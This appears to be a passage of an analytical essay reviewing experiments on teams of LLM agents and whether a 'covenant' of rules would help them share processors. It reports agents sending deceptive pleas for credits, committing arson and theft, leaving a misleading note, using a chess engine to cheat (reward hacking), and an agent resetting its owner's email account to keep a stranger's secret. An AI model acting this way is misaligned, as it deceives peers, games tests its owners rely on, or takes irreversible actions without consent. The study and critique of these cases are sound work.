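The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each worked alone and in four kinds of team. Independent agents worked separately, and the software joined their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, a coordinator divided the task and checked the results. In a debating team, the agents discussed the task until they reached a consensus. A hybrid team had a coordinator, but its members could also message each other. The table gives the share of tasks completed. Some of the figures for independent agents were calculated from the reported percentage changes.

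| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Planning in a game | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 35% | 28% |

Debating teams did slightly better than single agents at office work (66%) and web research (35%).

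Financial analysis divides naturally among agents. One can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. But in the planning game, each step depends on the one before. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, a second check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third craft the wall. Kim and colleagues count only the third agent's work as necessary.

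The agents in the processor pool already have separate jobs, so a covenant doesn't need to split up work that one agent could finish alone. It could still split up such work by accident, for example by requiring a second agent to approve every step of a long job.

Across the six tasks, single agents succeeded 45.5% of the time and centralised teams 44%, but the teams averaged 27.7 turns and the single agents 7.2. We can't work out the difference in cost from turns alone. Kim and colleagues say they gave every arrangement the same token budget, an average of 4,800 per attempt, which would mean the teams' turns were shorter. But they also report that a single agent had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as a centralised team. That couldn't happen with equal budgets and nearly equal success rates, so the number of turns is the safer measure.

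Using a team of agents mostly did not help on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This rule correctly predicted whether a team would help for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task on the two tasks that the researchers added later. A covenant likewise has little to add in a group that already cooperates.

However, the statistical evidence for the rule comes from six tasks. When the researchers accounted for this, the threshold term was no longer significant. A less surprising result remained, that teams do better on tasks that single agents also do well. Kim and colleagues take this as confirming the threshold, although it would hold without one. If the threshold is real, teams should help with fewer tasks as models improve.

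The number of turns also grew faster than team size. A curve fitted to the results predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, but these are extrapolations, since most of the teams had no more than four members. In a small test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash still did best with seven.

### Separating the covenant's share

To measure how much extra work a covenant creates, we need to compare its members with the same agents doing the same jobs on the same shared processors without a covenant. Suppose a job takes the freight agent 20 turns on its own machine, 26 when it has to queue for the shared processors, and 29 when it must also report its use and read the other members' reports. The covenant adds three turns. A comparison with the agent working alone would show nine extra turns, but six of those come from queuing.

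It's hard to change only one thing at a time when comparing institutions, but *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (2026) comes closer than most studies. It turns seven historical political institutions into designs for agent teams, then runs each design and a single agent on the same code with each of three models. A central body reviews the work in the design based on China's Tang dynasty, while agents pass work down a chain of specialists in the designs based on the Mongol and Soviet systems.

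But each design follows its historical original, so two designs can differ in their roles and stages as well as in whether anyone reviews the work. A difference in their results therefore wouldn't show how much review helps, and none of the designs is a covenant.

The simulated governments in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* have the same limitation. In that study, structure affected rule-breaking more than the choice of model did. But the three templates changed the officials, the chain of command and the economic background at once, so we can't tell which part of the structure mattered.

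### How errors spread

According to Kim and colleagues, independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by 4.4. Both figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures create. The chance of failing a task rose much less, by a factor of roughly 1.1 to 1.3.

The failure rate of such small teams couldn't rise by a factor of 17 anyway. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers agents that each handle one part of a task, make errors independently and pass every error on. It shows that a team of n such agents fails at most n times as often as one agent handling one part. If each of three agents errs 10% of the time, the team fails 27% of the time.

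A single agent that did all three parts with the same error rate would also fail 27% of the time, so dividing the work doesn't cause those failures. If a coordinator then catches three-quarters of the errors, and is equally good at catching them in every part, the failure rate drops to about 7%.

Coordinators caught errors. Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams contradicted themselves at a rate of 9.1%, compared with a baseline of 12.3 to 18.7%. They left out earlier information 8.3% of the time, compared with a baseline of 15.8 to 25.2%. But they also had a 1.8% rate of failures that only a team can have, such as agents misreading a message or clashing over who should do what.

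Those failures were nearly seven times as common in hybrid teams, at 12.4%, and hybrid teams completed no more tasks overall. This supports the hypothesis that extra coordination mechanisms add points of failure, at least for teams that combine two ways of coordinating. A covenant with both a central monitor and a duty to consult every other member might have the same problem.

### Breakdowns that any team can have

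*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) classified breakdowns in more than 1,600 logs from seven popular frameworks for building agent teams. It identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. Some come from the system's design, as when agents repeat a finished step or don't follow the task's specification. Others arise between agents, as when one ignores another's input or guesses instead of asking. The rest come from inadequate checking. The researchers developed the categories from 150 of the logs, and the annotators agreed closely (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

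A covenant could prevent some of these failures, for example by requiring members to ask when an instruction is unclear. But it would also add steps that agents could repeat and messages they could ignore.

Agents with different owners, like those in the processor pool, fail in somewhat different ways. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that have separate owners and keep private records. Three of the older failure categories, including repeated steps and lost conversation history, don't apply to these agents because they require a shared process. New failures replace them, in which an agent may never discover that another has the ability it needs, or may discover it only if somebody words the request the right way.

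Separate records don't prevent duplicated work, though. The hospital's agent and the freight agent could each audit the same log without knowing the other had done so. An instruction not to repeat steps wouldn't help, since neither agent would be repeating its own steps. They would need a shared list of finished audits, one of the few covenant records that could directly save work.

Lists of failures also need a comparison with successes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) built its failure categories from multi-round discussions that ended in a wrong answer, and acknowledges that this leaves out problems in discussions that ended in a right one. If agents repeated themselves in 30% of both failed and successful runs, repetition probably wouldn't be why the failed runs failed, though it might still waste money.

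### Replacing the agents but keeping the rules

Even if the pool's scheduler refused every double booking, members could still waste hours attempting them. Something similar happened in *Where Reliability Lives*, which tested whether reliability comes from the agents or from the rules around them.

The experiment used a simulated mining settlement where five agents drew water, dug ore and hauled it. Software checked every action against the state of the simulated world, then either recorded it in a permanent ledger or rejected it with a reason. The original agents were simple programs with stored beliefs. The researchers damaged, deceived or replaced them but left the checking software unchanged.

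When the researchers removed the filter that decided which observations an agent remembered, the number of stored beliefs rose from about 800 to 44,000, and accepted actions fell from an average of 16.7 to 5.7 a week. When they shut the agents down in the middle of a task, the restarted agents recovered their duties from the ledger. The first accepted action came 20 simulated minutes after the shutdown, and no work was counted twice.

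Then the researchers replaced the agents with a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. It claimed to have completed a duty 2,581 times, and every claim was true. The software never had a false claim to reject, so the result is stronger evidence about the model than about the software.

Throughout these changes, the ledger recorded a single agreed history and the software refused every invalid action, but attempting those actions still took effort. When another agent had reserved a resource, the original agents tried to use it about 41 times per run, while the language model tried once in every run except one, when it tried three times. The rules and the reservation were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the agents. The researchers don't know whether the model stopped because it understood the refusal.

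Deception wasted even more effort. The researchers told agents about a load of ore that didn't exist. Agents that trusted the source tried about 900 times per run to act on the lie, while agents that distrusted it never tried. The software rejected all 5,455 attempts. The rules of this settlement determined which actions took effect, but the amount of wasted effort depended largely on the agents' reasoning.

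More informative refusals didn't reduce the waste. The original agents retried about as often whether the software gave a specific reason or a generic failure signal. They completed more actions with the generic signal (24, compared with 16), and the researchers couldn't explain why. For the processor pool, this probably means only that the scheduler's careful explanations add overhead without any benefit if the agents have no way of using them.

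The rules could also be badly made. In a separate set of runs, a tribunal decided who had sabotaged the mine. Adding a rule that kept a record of what an inspector had believed before noticing an alarming sign cut false accusations from 44 to 4 in 107 verdicts. When the researchers corrupted these records, false accusations rose about tenfold. A routine indicator of whether the verdicts had sufficient grounds appeared to improve at the same time, so an institution's own checks can miss its failures.

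These results come from one simulated world, which the researchers designed to enforce the properties they tested. Most conditions with altered agents had only three runs. No capable agent was looking for a way around the rules, as a freight agent with an urgent deadline might. The experiment also didn't change the agents and the rules at the same time.

### When recovery keeps up with drift

Refusing an agent's action doesn't correct the belief that led to it. In three of the settlement's runs, an original agent came to believe that a delivered load still needed hauling, and then tried to haul it an average of 828 times in a simulated week.

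A contract governing an agent's behaviour can include a recovery step, such as making the agent reread its obligations after a refusal. How well this limits the build-up of errors depends on how fast the agent drifts and how fast it recovers. Suppose an agent's departure from the agreed behaviour grows by a units each day, and recovery removes a fraction g of the total each day. The departure levels off at a/g, where daily recovery equals daily drift. If a is 1 unit, it levels off at 5 units when g is 20% and at 10 units when g is 10%.

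This assumes that drift adds the same amount each day. Drift may instead compound, because an agent that reads its own mistakes in the log can treat them as precedents. If the departure also grows each day by a fraction r of its current size, it settles at a/(g − r), but only if g is larger than r. The limit doubles from 5 units to 10 when r is 10%, and disappears when r is 20% or more.

The calculation also assumes that the departure is measured accurately and that recovery always works. The second assumption failed for the settlement's original agents because no part of their decision-making used the refusals. Their g was therefore zero, however clear the software's explanations were.

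A promise of bounded drift is therefore only as reliable as the measured values of g and r. A group average isn't enough, because the other agents can raise it while one agent keeps failing and never recovers. In the processor pool, the owners could estimate both rates by recording how far each agent's requests exceed its needs before and after each correction. But they would first need a way to determine those needs, and the lack of one also makes "no more than you need" hard to enforce.

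### Insurance or redundant work

A second check is useful if it saves more work than it requires. Suppose a first audit of the pool's log leaves errors in 2% of entries, and each uncaught error wastes 50 hours of the group's processor time. A second audit that catches half of those errors saves an average of 0.5 hours per entry. The audit is worth doing if it takes 0.2 hours per entry, including the time lost when it flags correct entries. An auditor that misses mostly the same kinds of errors as the first might catch only a tenth of the remaining ones. Its audit would be redundant because it would save 0.1 hours per entry and still take 0.2.

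The pool's owners have to judge the check over many entries, because even a good check finds nothing most of the time. They could plant known errors in the log and count how many the second auditor finds that the first missed. Counting everything the second auditor finds would be misleading, since the first might already have caught most of those errors.

Existing measurements of redundancy don't distinguish repetition that improves the result from repetition that doesn't. Kim and colleagues define redundancy in one place as the similarity of agents' outputs, and in another as the share of subtasks that more than one agent performed. Higher redundancy was associated with lower success, but the correlation was only −0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in success.

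The settlement's tribunal shows more clearly when another source of evidence helps. With no readable physical evidence, a tribunal that consulted the agents' beliefs falsely accused someone in 60 of 102 cases, while a tribunal without access to those beliefs left all 102 unresolved. The beliefs added nothing reliable, because nobody had seen the crimes. Wherever an eligible agent was available, the researchers then gave one agent a true eyewitness account of the crime. With these accounts, consulting beliefs led the tribunal to correctly name 16 culprits who would otherwise have escaped, and the accounts never led it to name an innocent agent.

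Further review can also lead agents to drop a correct answer. In one forecasting case in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that criticised each other's views abandoned a minority view that had been right. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones made a confident forecast without checking that the earlier ones had found real evidence. This team appeared to have several layers of checking, but none of its agents had checked anything. These individual cases show that such failures happen, but not how often.

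Duplication becomes a larger problem when agents can produce ideas easily. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, cite a study in which about 95% of 4,000 research ideas from language models were duplicates. In their own system of about ten thousand research agents, a few hundred lead agents compete for computing power by writing proposals, and one small call for proposals attracted nearly 100. Writing a proposal takes an agent very little effort, but three automated judges then have to read each one and score its method, value and boldness.

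The method and value judges' average scores were within a point of each other on a 100-point scale. One of the judges is probably redundant if they also score individual proposals similarly, but both may be useful if only their averages match.

Some of the repeated work in this system was valuable. One group of agents had reported a small gain from starting a language model's training with an enlarged version of a smaller, already trained model. A second group, with no stake in that result, rebuilt the whole experiment and included the smaller model's training in the total compute. It found a gain more than twice as large, equivalent to reaching the same quality with about 30% less compute. Other groups that tested the claim didn't all agree, and the papers haven't had external review.

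By rebuilding the experiment, the second group could find out whether the result depended on the first group's choice of data and accounting. A rerun with the same choices would have cost nearly as much and might have shown only that the first group could repeat its own calculation. The example shows that repeating work can change a conclusion. But Asaria and colleagues haven't yet compared their system with a central planner or an unorganised group given the same computing power, so the example doesn't show that the institution produced more knowledge for the money.

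## Observation of long-running agent groups and small trials of covenants

AI agents that run side by side for weeks have time to form habits, alliances and feuds, which a 12-round game hardly allows. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put groups of ten agents into simulated towns for a planned 15 days and gave every town the same constitution. The agents in one town added 32 articles to the constitution and committed no crimes, while all ten agents in another were dead within four days.

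### Five towns, one constitution

Each town has more than 40 places, including a library, a police station and a town hall. Agents constantly lose energy and die if they run out. Recharging costs credits, which agents earn by presenting their achievements to one another and winning votes. They can also steal credits, punch each other and set buildings on fire. Their instructions and tool descriptions label these acts illegal or criminal, but the software doesn't block them, so the prohibitions are a written constitution in the sense used here.

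The agents can also make their own rules. A proposal passes if 70% of them support it, and an administrator program then carries it out, whether it adds an article or removes a member. Like the laws that agents wrote for the simulated lake, these rules bind even members who voted against them.

Four towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth used all four models. The crime totals below come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a report by Emergence AI, which ran the experiment. The other figures come from the paper.

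| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added | Confirmed deceptive messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 | 12 |

The Gemini agents developed what the news site Verdict calls an elaborate constitutional system, yet they committed 111 arsons and got into 507 physical conflicts. The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes, but they neglected their own survival and all died within a week.

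In the Claude town, which press coverage described as a deliberative democracy, agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals. 98% of the votes were in favour, leaving about seven against. The company calls this a "rubber-stamp dynamic". The voting rule may partly explain it, because the proposer counts as a supporter and a proposal passes automatically once six more agents back it. The town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, so agents that would have objected may often not have voted before a proposal passed.

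The Claude agents also broke the rules in ways that the crime count did not include. Some told their neighbours that they had no credits left and would shut down unless somebody sent one, although the town's ledger showed they still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such messages, more than in any other town, but they counted a claim sent to five agents as five messages. The processor pool has no similar ledger of what the hospital's agent needs.

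### Why the towns can't show what the constitution did

All five towns had the same constitution and voting rules, so these can't explain why the towns turned out differently. To find out what the constitution contributed, the researchers would need a Claude town without one. If that town also had no crime, the 32 articles were probably overhead. The Gemini town needs the same comparison, because without a constitution its agents might have committed 2,000 crimes or 400.

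Comparing models is also difficult with one run each. The agents in a town react to one another, and an early punch can start a feud that lasts for days, so ten agents in one town are closer to one observation than ten. Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and say the overall pattern was consistent, but they give figures for only one "representative" run per town and don't report how much the others varied. They present the results as illustrations and make no causal claims about the models. Running all five populations with and without the constitution, five times each, would take 50 runs.

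The order of events also doesn't show that the laws prevented crime. The Claude agents passed twelve laws on the first day and then went two weeks without crime, but agents inclined to follow rules would probably do both even if the laws had no effect. The paper doesn't measure whether the agents obeyed the laws they passed.

The agents' instructions probably caused some of the violence. Every agent had to maintain its "influence", and the prompt listed punching as one way to raise it, though it also described violence as criminal. The researchers told the conflict mediator agent to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. With different job descriptions, the town might have had far fewer fights under the same constitution.

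The company also has a commercial interest in the results. Fortune (2026) describes it as an enterprise AI startup, and according to Verdict it builds agents and the systems that coordinate them for businesses. Satya Nitta, its chief executive and an author of the paper, told Verdict that the study shows the need for a separate safety layer based on formal verification, mathematical proof that a system stays within set limits. The experiment didn't test this advice, which may be good, because no town had such a layer. The researchers had deliberately left arson available to see whether agents would use it. The company says it has released its prompts and logs, so others can check the figures. For the mixed town, the company reports 352 crimes, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237.

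### One agent's revenge

The best-known finding is that Claude agents kept the rules in their own town but broke them in the mixed one. Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers.

The two Claude agents in the mixed town took 8,168 actions between them and broke the rules three times. One of them, Kade, committed all three violations against Flora, a Gemini agent that had burned down Kade's home twice and the shared library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and then stole its credits twice.

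Nobody in the Claude town burned down Kade's home. An agent that always retaliates against arson would have had a clean record there and a bad one in the mixed town, even if it learned nothing from its neighbours. Adding a programmed arsonist to the Claude town would help to distinguish retaliation from behaviour learned from neighbours.

In a repeated game, the threat of retaliation makes a promise worth keeping, but Kade's retaliation broke the town's rules. A covenant therefore has to say what a wronged member may do. Kade could have filed a complaint at the police station or proposed a sanction at the town hall. If members don't expect those routes to work, they may take revenge instead.

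Grok agents changed in the other direction, breaking the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that calmer neighbours restrained them. But the mixed town had only three Grok agents, who held just three of the ten roles. Individual agents also varied a great deal. Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 91% of the crimes in the paper's breakdown. Crimes made up 7.8% of Flora's actions and 3.1% of Mira's, compared with 0.6% of the third Gemini agent's.

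Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off. The paper mentions self-restraint as one possible reason, but the company's report links the change to the death of seven agents. After Mira and its partner had both turned to arson, Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal and, according to Verdict, also voted to remove its partner. If those votes removed the two main offenders, the crime count would have levelled off even if no other agent had changed its behaviour. In that case, expulsion by vote would have curbed crime after the written prohibitions had failed to do so.

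### Rules that outlive their authors

A covenant for the processor pool has to survive the replacement of every agent that accepted it. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab, offers some evidence on whether written rules can do this. Its agents live on a grid for at most 100 time steps, while the simulation can run for 3,000. They gather food, have offspring and leave written notes, which the study calls artefacts. An agent can make a note permanent, so whether later agents use a note is more informative than whether it outlives its author.

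Agents repeatedly revised old notes or built new ones on them, and in the standard version of the simulation the longest chain of descent averaged 175 steps. In one run, an agent posted an order at step 2,603 that everyone report to a certain square. Others answered with manifestos for freedom, and a new order threatening disobedient agents appeared at step 2,790. That was 187 steps later, so the dispute had outlived every agent alive when it began, but this doesn't show that agents kept any particular rule for that long.

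The study also compared runs in which agents could read notes with runs in which they could only write them. Without readable notes, agents shared less, attacked each other more, and divided less of the work within their groups. But these populations survived longer, for an average of 2,251 steps compared with 1,671. The researchers think this was probably because the agents had less to process. If so, a shared record made agents more cooperative but also burdened them, as two of the rival hypotheses about covenants would predict. Each version had only five runs, however, and a language model judged which actions counted as sharing or aggression.

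Most of the notes repeated earlier ones. On the study's scale of novelty, only about one note in 250 was more than slightly new. Some repetition may have been useful, since a reminder of a rule can help without being original. A permanent record can also preserve lies. One agent warned in a note that food was scarce in the south, and its private reasoning shows it hoped to keep others away and have a clear path for itself.

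Cognizant's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026), a popular account of the same experiments, describes agents that gave their energy away just before they died, although in theory an agent with no future has no reason to cooperate. One wrote in a note that it was giving 10 units to another agent to help sustain its efforts. This is weaker evidence of loyalty than it seems, because energy is worthless to an agent whose lifespan is about to end.

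### A promise kept at the owner's expense

Agents with real tools can do damage by keeping a promise. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, file storage and a shared chat service, and invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to make the agents fail. The study was designed to find examples of failure, not to estimate how often failures occur.

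One researcher asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed, but then revealed that a secret existed, and the researcher asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so after more pressure it offered to reset the whole email account, asked for confirmation and went ahead. Ash lost access to its owner's mail system, and nobody had verified that the secret was gone.

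Ash made a promise to a stranger and used its owner's property to keep it. In the processor pool, the freight agent might similarly promise the hospital complete confidentiality and then delete a log that the freight company needs. A covenant should limit what members can promise on their owners' behalf and require an owner's consent before an agent does anything irreversible to keep its word.

In a second failure, an agent got stuck in a loop, replying to emails it had already answered. This happened because the researchers had told it to check its email and respond when appropriate, but not when to stop. After several days of changes, they fixed the problem by restricting the agent to unread messages. A covenant that required members to acknowledge every message could cause the same problem between two agents. The software in this study wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default, so two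 agents that answered each other every time they woke would exchange 96 messages a day without doing any work.

In the third, more encouraging case, two agents reportedly agreed on a shared safety policy without anyone telling them to. That is close to a covenant, and it suggests that agents can form one on their own. A single case isn't enough to tell how often this happens or whether agents stick to such a policy when it becomes inconvenient.

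Cooperation among agents doesn't require a covenant and isn't always good. In one incident in 2026, agents without a covenant cooperated on a large scale, and the effect was harmful.

### A pilot that measured word use

The Concord of Coexistence proposes rules for groups of agents, such as preserving minority opinions and recording which memories influenced a decision. Its pilot compared agents with and without memory and didn't vary any of those rules, so it didn't test the Concord itself.

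In a pilot, three copies of Claude took the roles of proposer, critic and synthesiser and discussed a series of claims for about 50 rounds. On average, their word frequencies differed by almost the same amount with memory (0.294) as without it (0.292), on a scale where 0 means identical use of words. However, the differences tended to grow over time when the agents had memory (correlation 0.51, p = 0.0007), while the correlation without memory was only 0.12.

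That p-value is far too low. The pilot averaged results over about 40 sliding windows of ten rounds, but each window shares nine rounds with the next, so only about five don't overlap. With five independent points, a correlation of 0.5 has a p-value of about 0.45. Even if all 40 windows were independent, the difference between the two correlations would just miss the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p ≈ 0.06).

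The author warns that the significance is only preliminary and concedes that it may all be "institutional theater", in which the three roles encourage different writing styles and memory reinforces them. A critic agent that uses the word "however" more often each day isn't necessarily getting better at criticism. To learn whether the Concord makes agents safer, the author would have to measure something like the number of false claims the agents accept with the Concord's rules on and off.

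### Ninety-five words before a game of chess

A trial from September 2026 varied an agreement and measured behaviour. According to echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking*, ten agents running GPT-6 Astra each played chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. Each was told that the test was of its own ability and that only a win would count. The agents could also discover a service on the computer that would let Stockfish choose their moves, and three of the ten used it.

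Another ten agents first received a 95-word agreement that offered honesty and respect, addressed them as equals and allowed them to decline. None declined. The agreement didn't mention chess engines, but none of them used the service, and all ten lost.

This difference could easily be due to chance. If the agreement had no effect and three of the 20 agents were going to cheat anyway, all three would be in the group without the agreement 10.5% of the time (120 of the 1,140 ways to choose three agents from 20). An equally lopsided result in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided exact p-value is about 0.21. Even if the true rate of cheating under the agreement were 26%, none of the ten agents would cheat in about 5% of trials. With twice as many agents and the same proportions, the p-value would fall to about 0.02.

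Other features of the trial make the result hard to interpret. The author, whose site sells consulting on the use of AI, ran the two groups one after the other instead of mixing them. No group received 95 words about something else, so any effect might come from the extra text. Goodhart Labs, which designed the chess test, had found that Astra used the engine in 18 of 20 games (90%) when different software ran the agent, compared with 30% in this trial before any agreement. The choice of software may therefore matter more than the agreement. echohive acknowledges most of these limits and doesn't claim to have shown cause and effect.

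Each agent in the trial also played alone and made its agreement with the experimenter, so this wasn't a covenant among agents. The trial is relevant because the obligation was broad, nothing enforced it, and the agent had to work out for itself what honesty required. The promise never to take more hours than one needs would require the same kind of judgment.

Whether the ten losses count against the agreement depends on what the owner wanted. At least two of the agents that used the engine won, so the agents might have won a few more games without the agreement. But the test was meant to measure how well the model plays. A win with Stockfish's help would overstate the model's ability, and somebody who relied on that result might give the model work it can't do. An honest loss gives the owner an accurate result. The agents also finished their games, so these weren't needless refusals.

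An owner who only needed to win, and was allowed to use an engine, would see it differently. The task never explicitly prohibited the engine, and one agent announced that it would use one. If that agent's owner had no objection, avoiding the engine would be a real loss, like the points agents gave up under the constitution in the delegation study.

Honesty in the processor pool would have a different kind of disadvantage. If the hospital's agent admits that it needs only 200 hours, the other two companies gain 100 hours, but the hospital's overnight job may finish later than if the agent had claimed 300. Nobody in the chess trial gained from an agent's restraint in this way, so even a much larger version couldn't show whether agents keep their word when someone else benefits.
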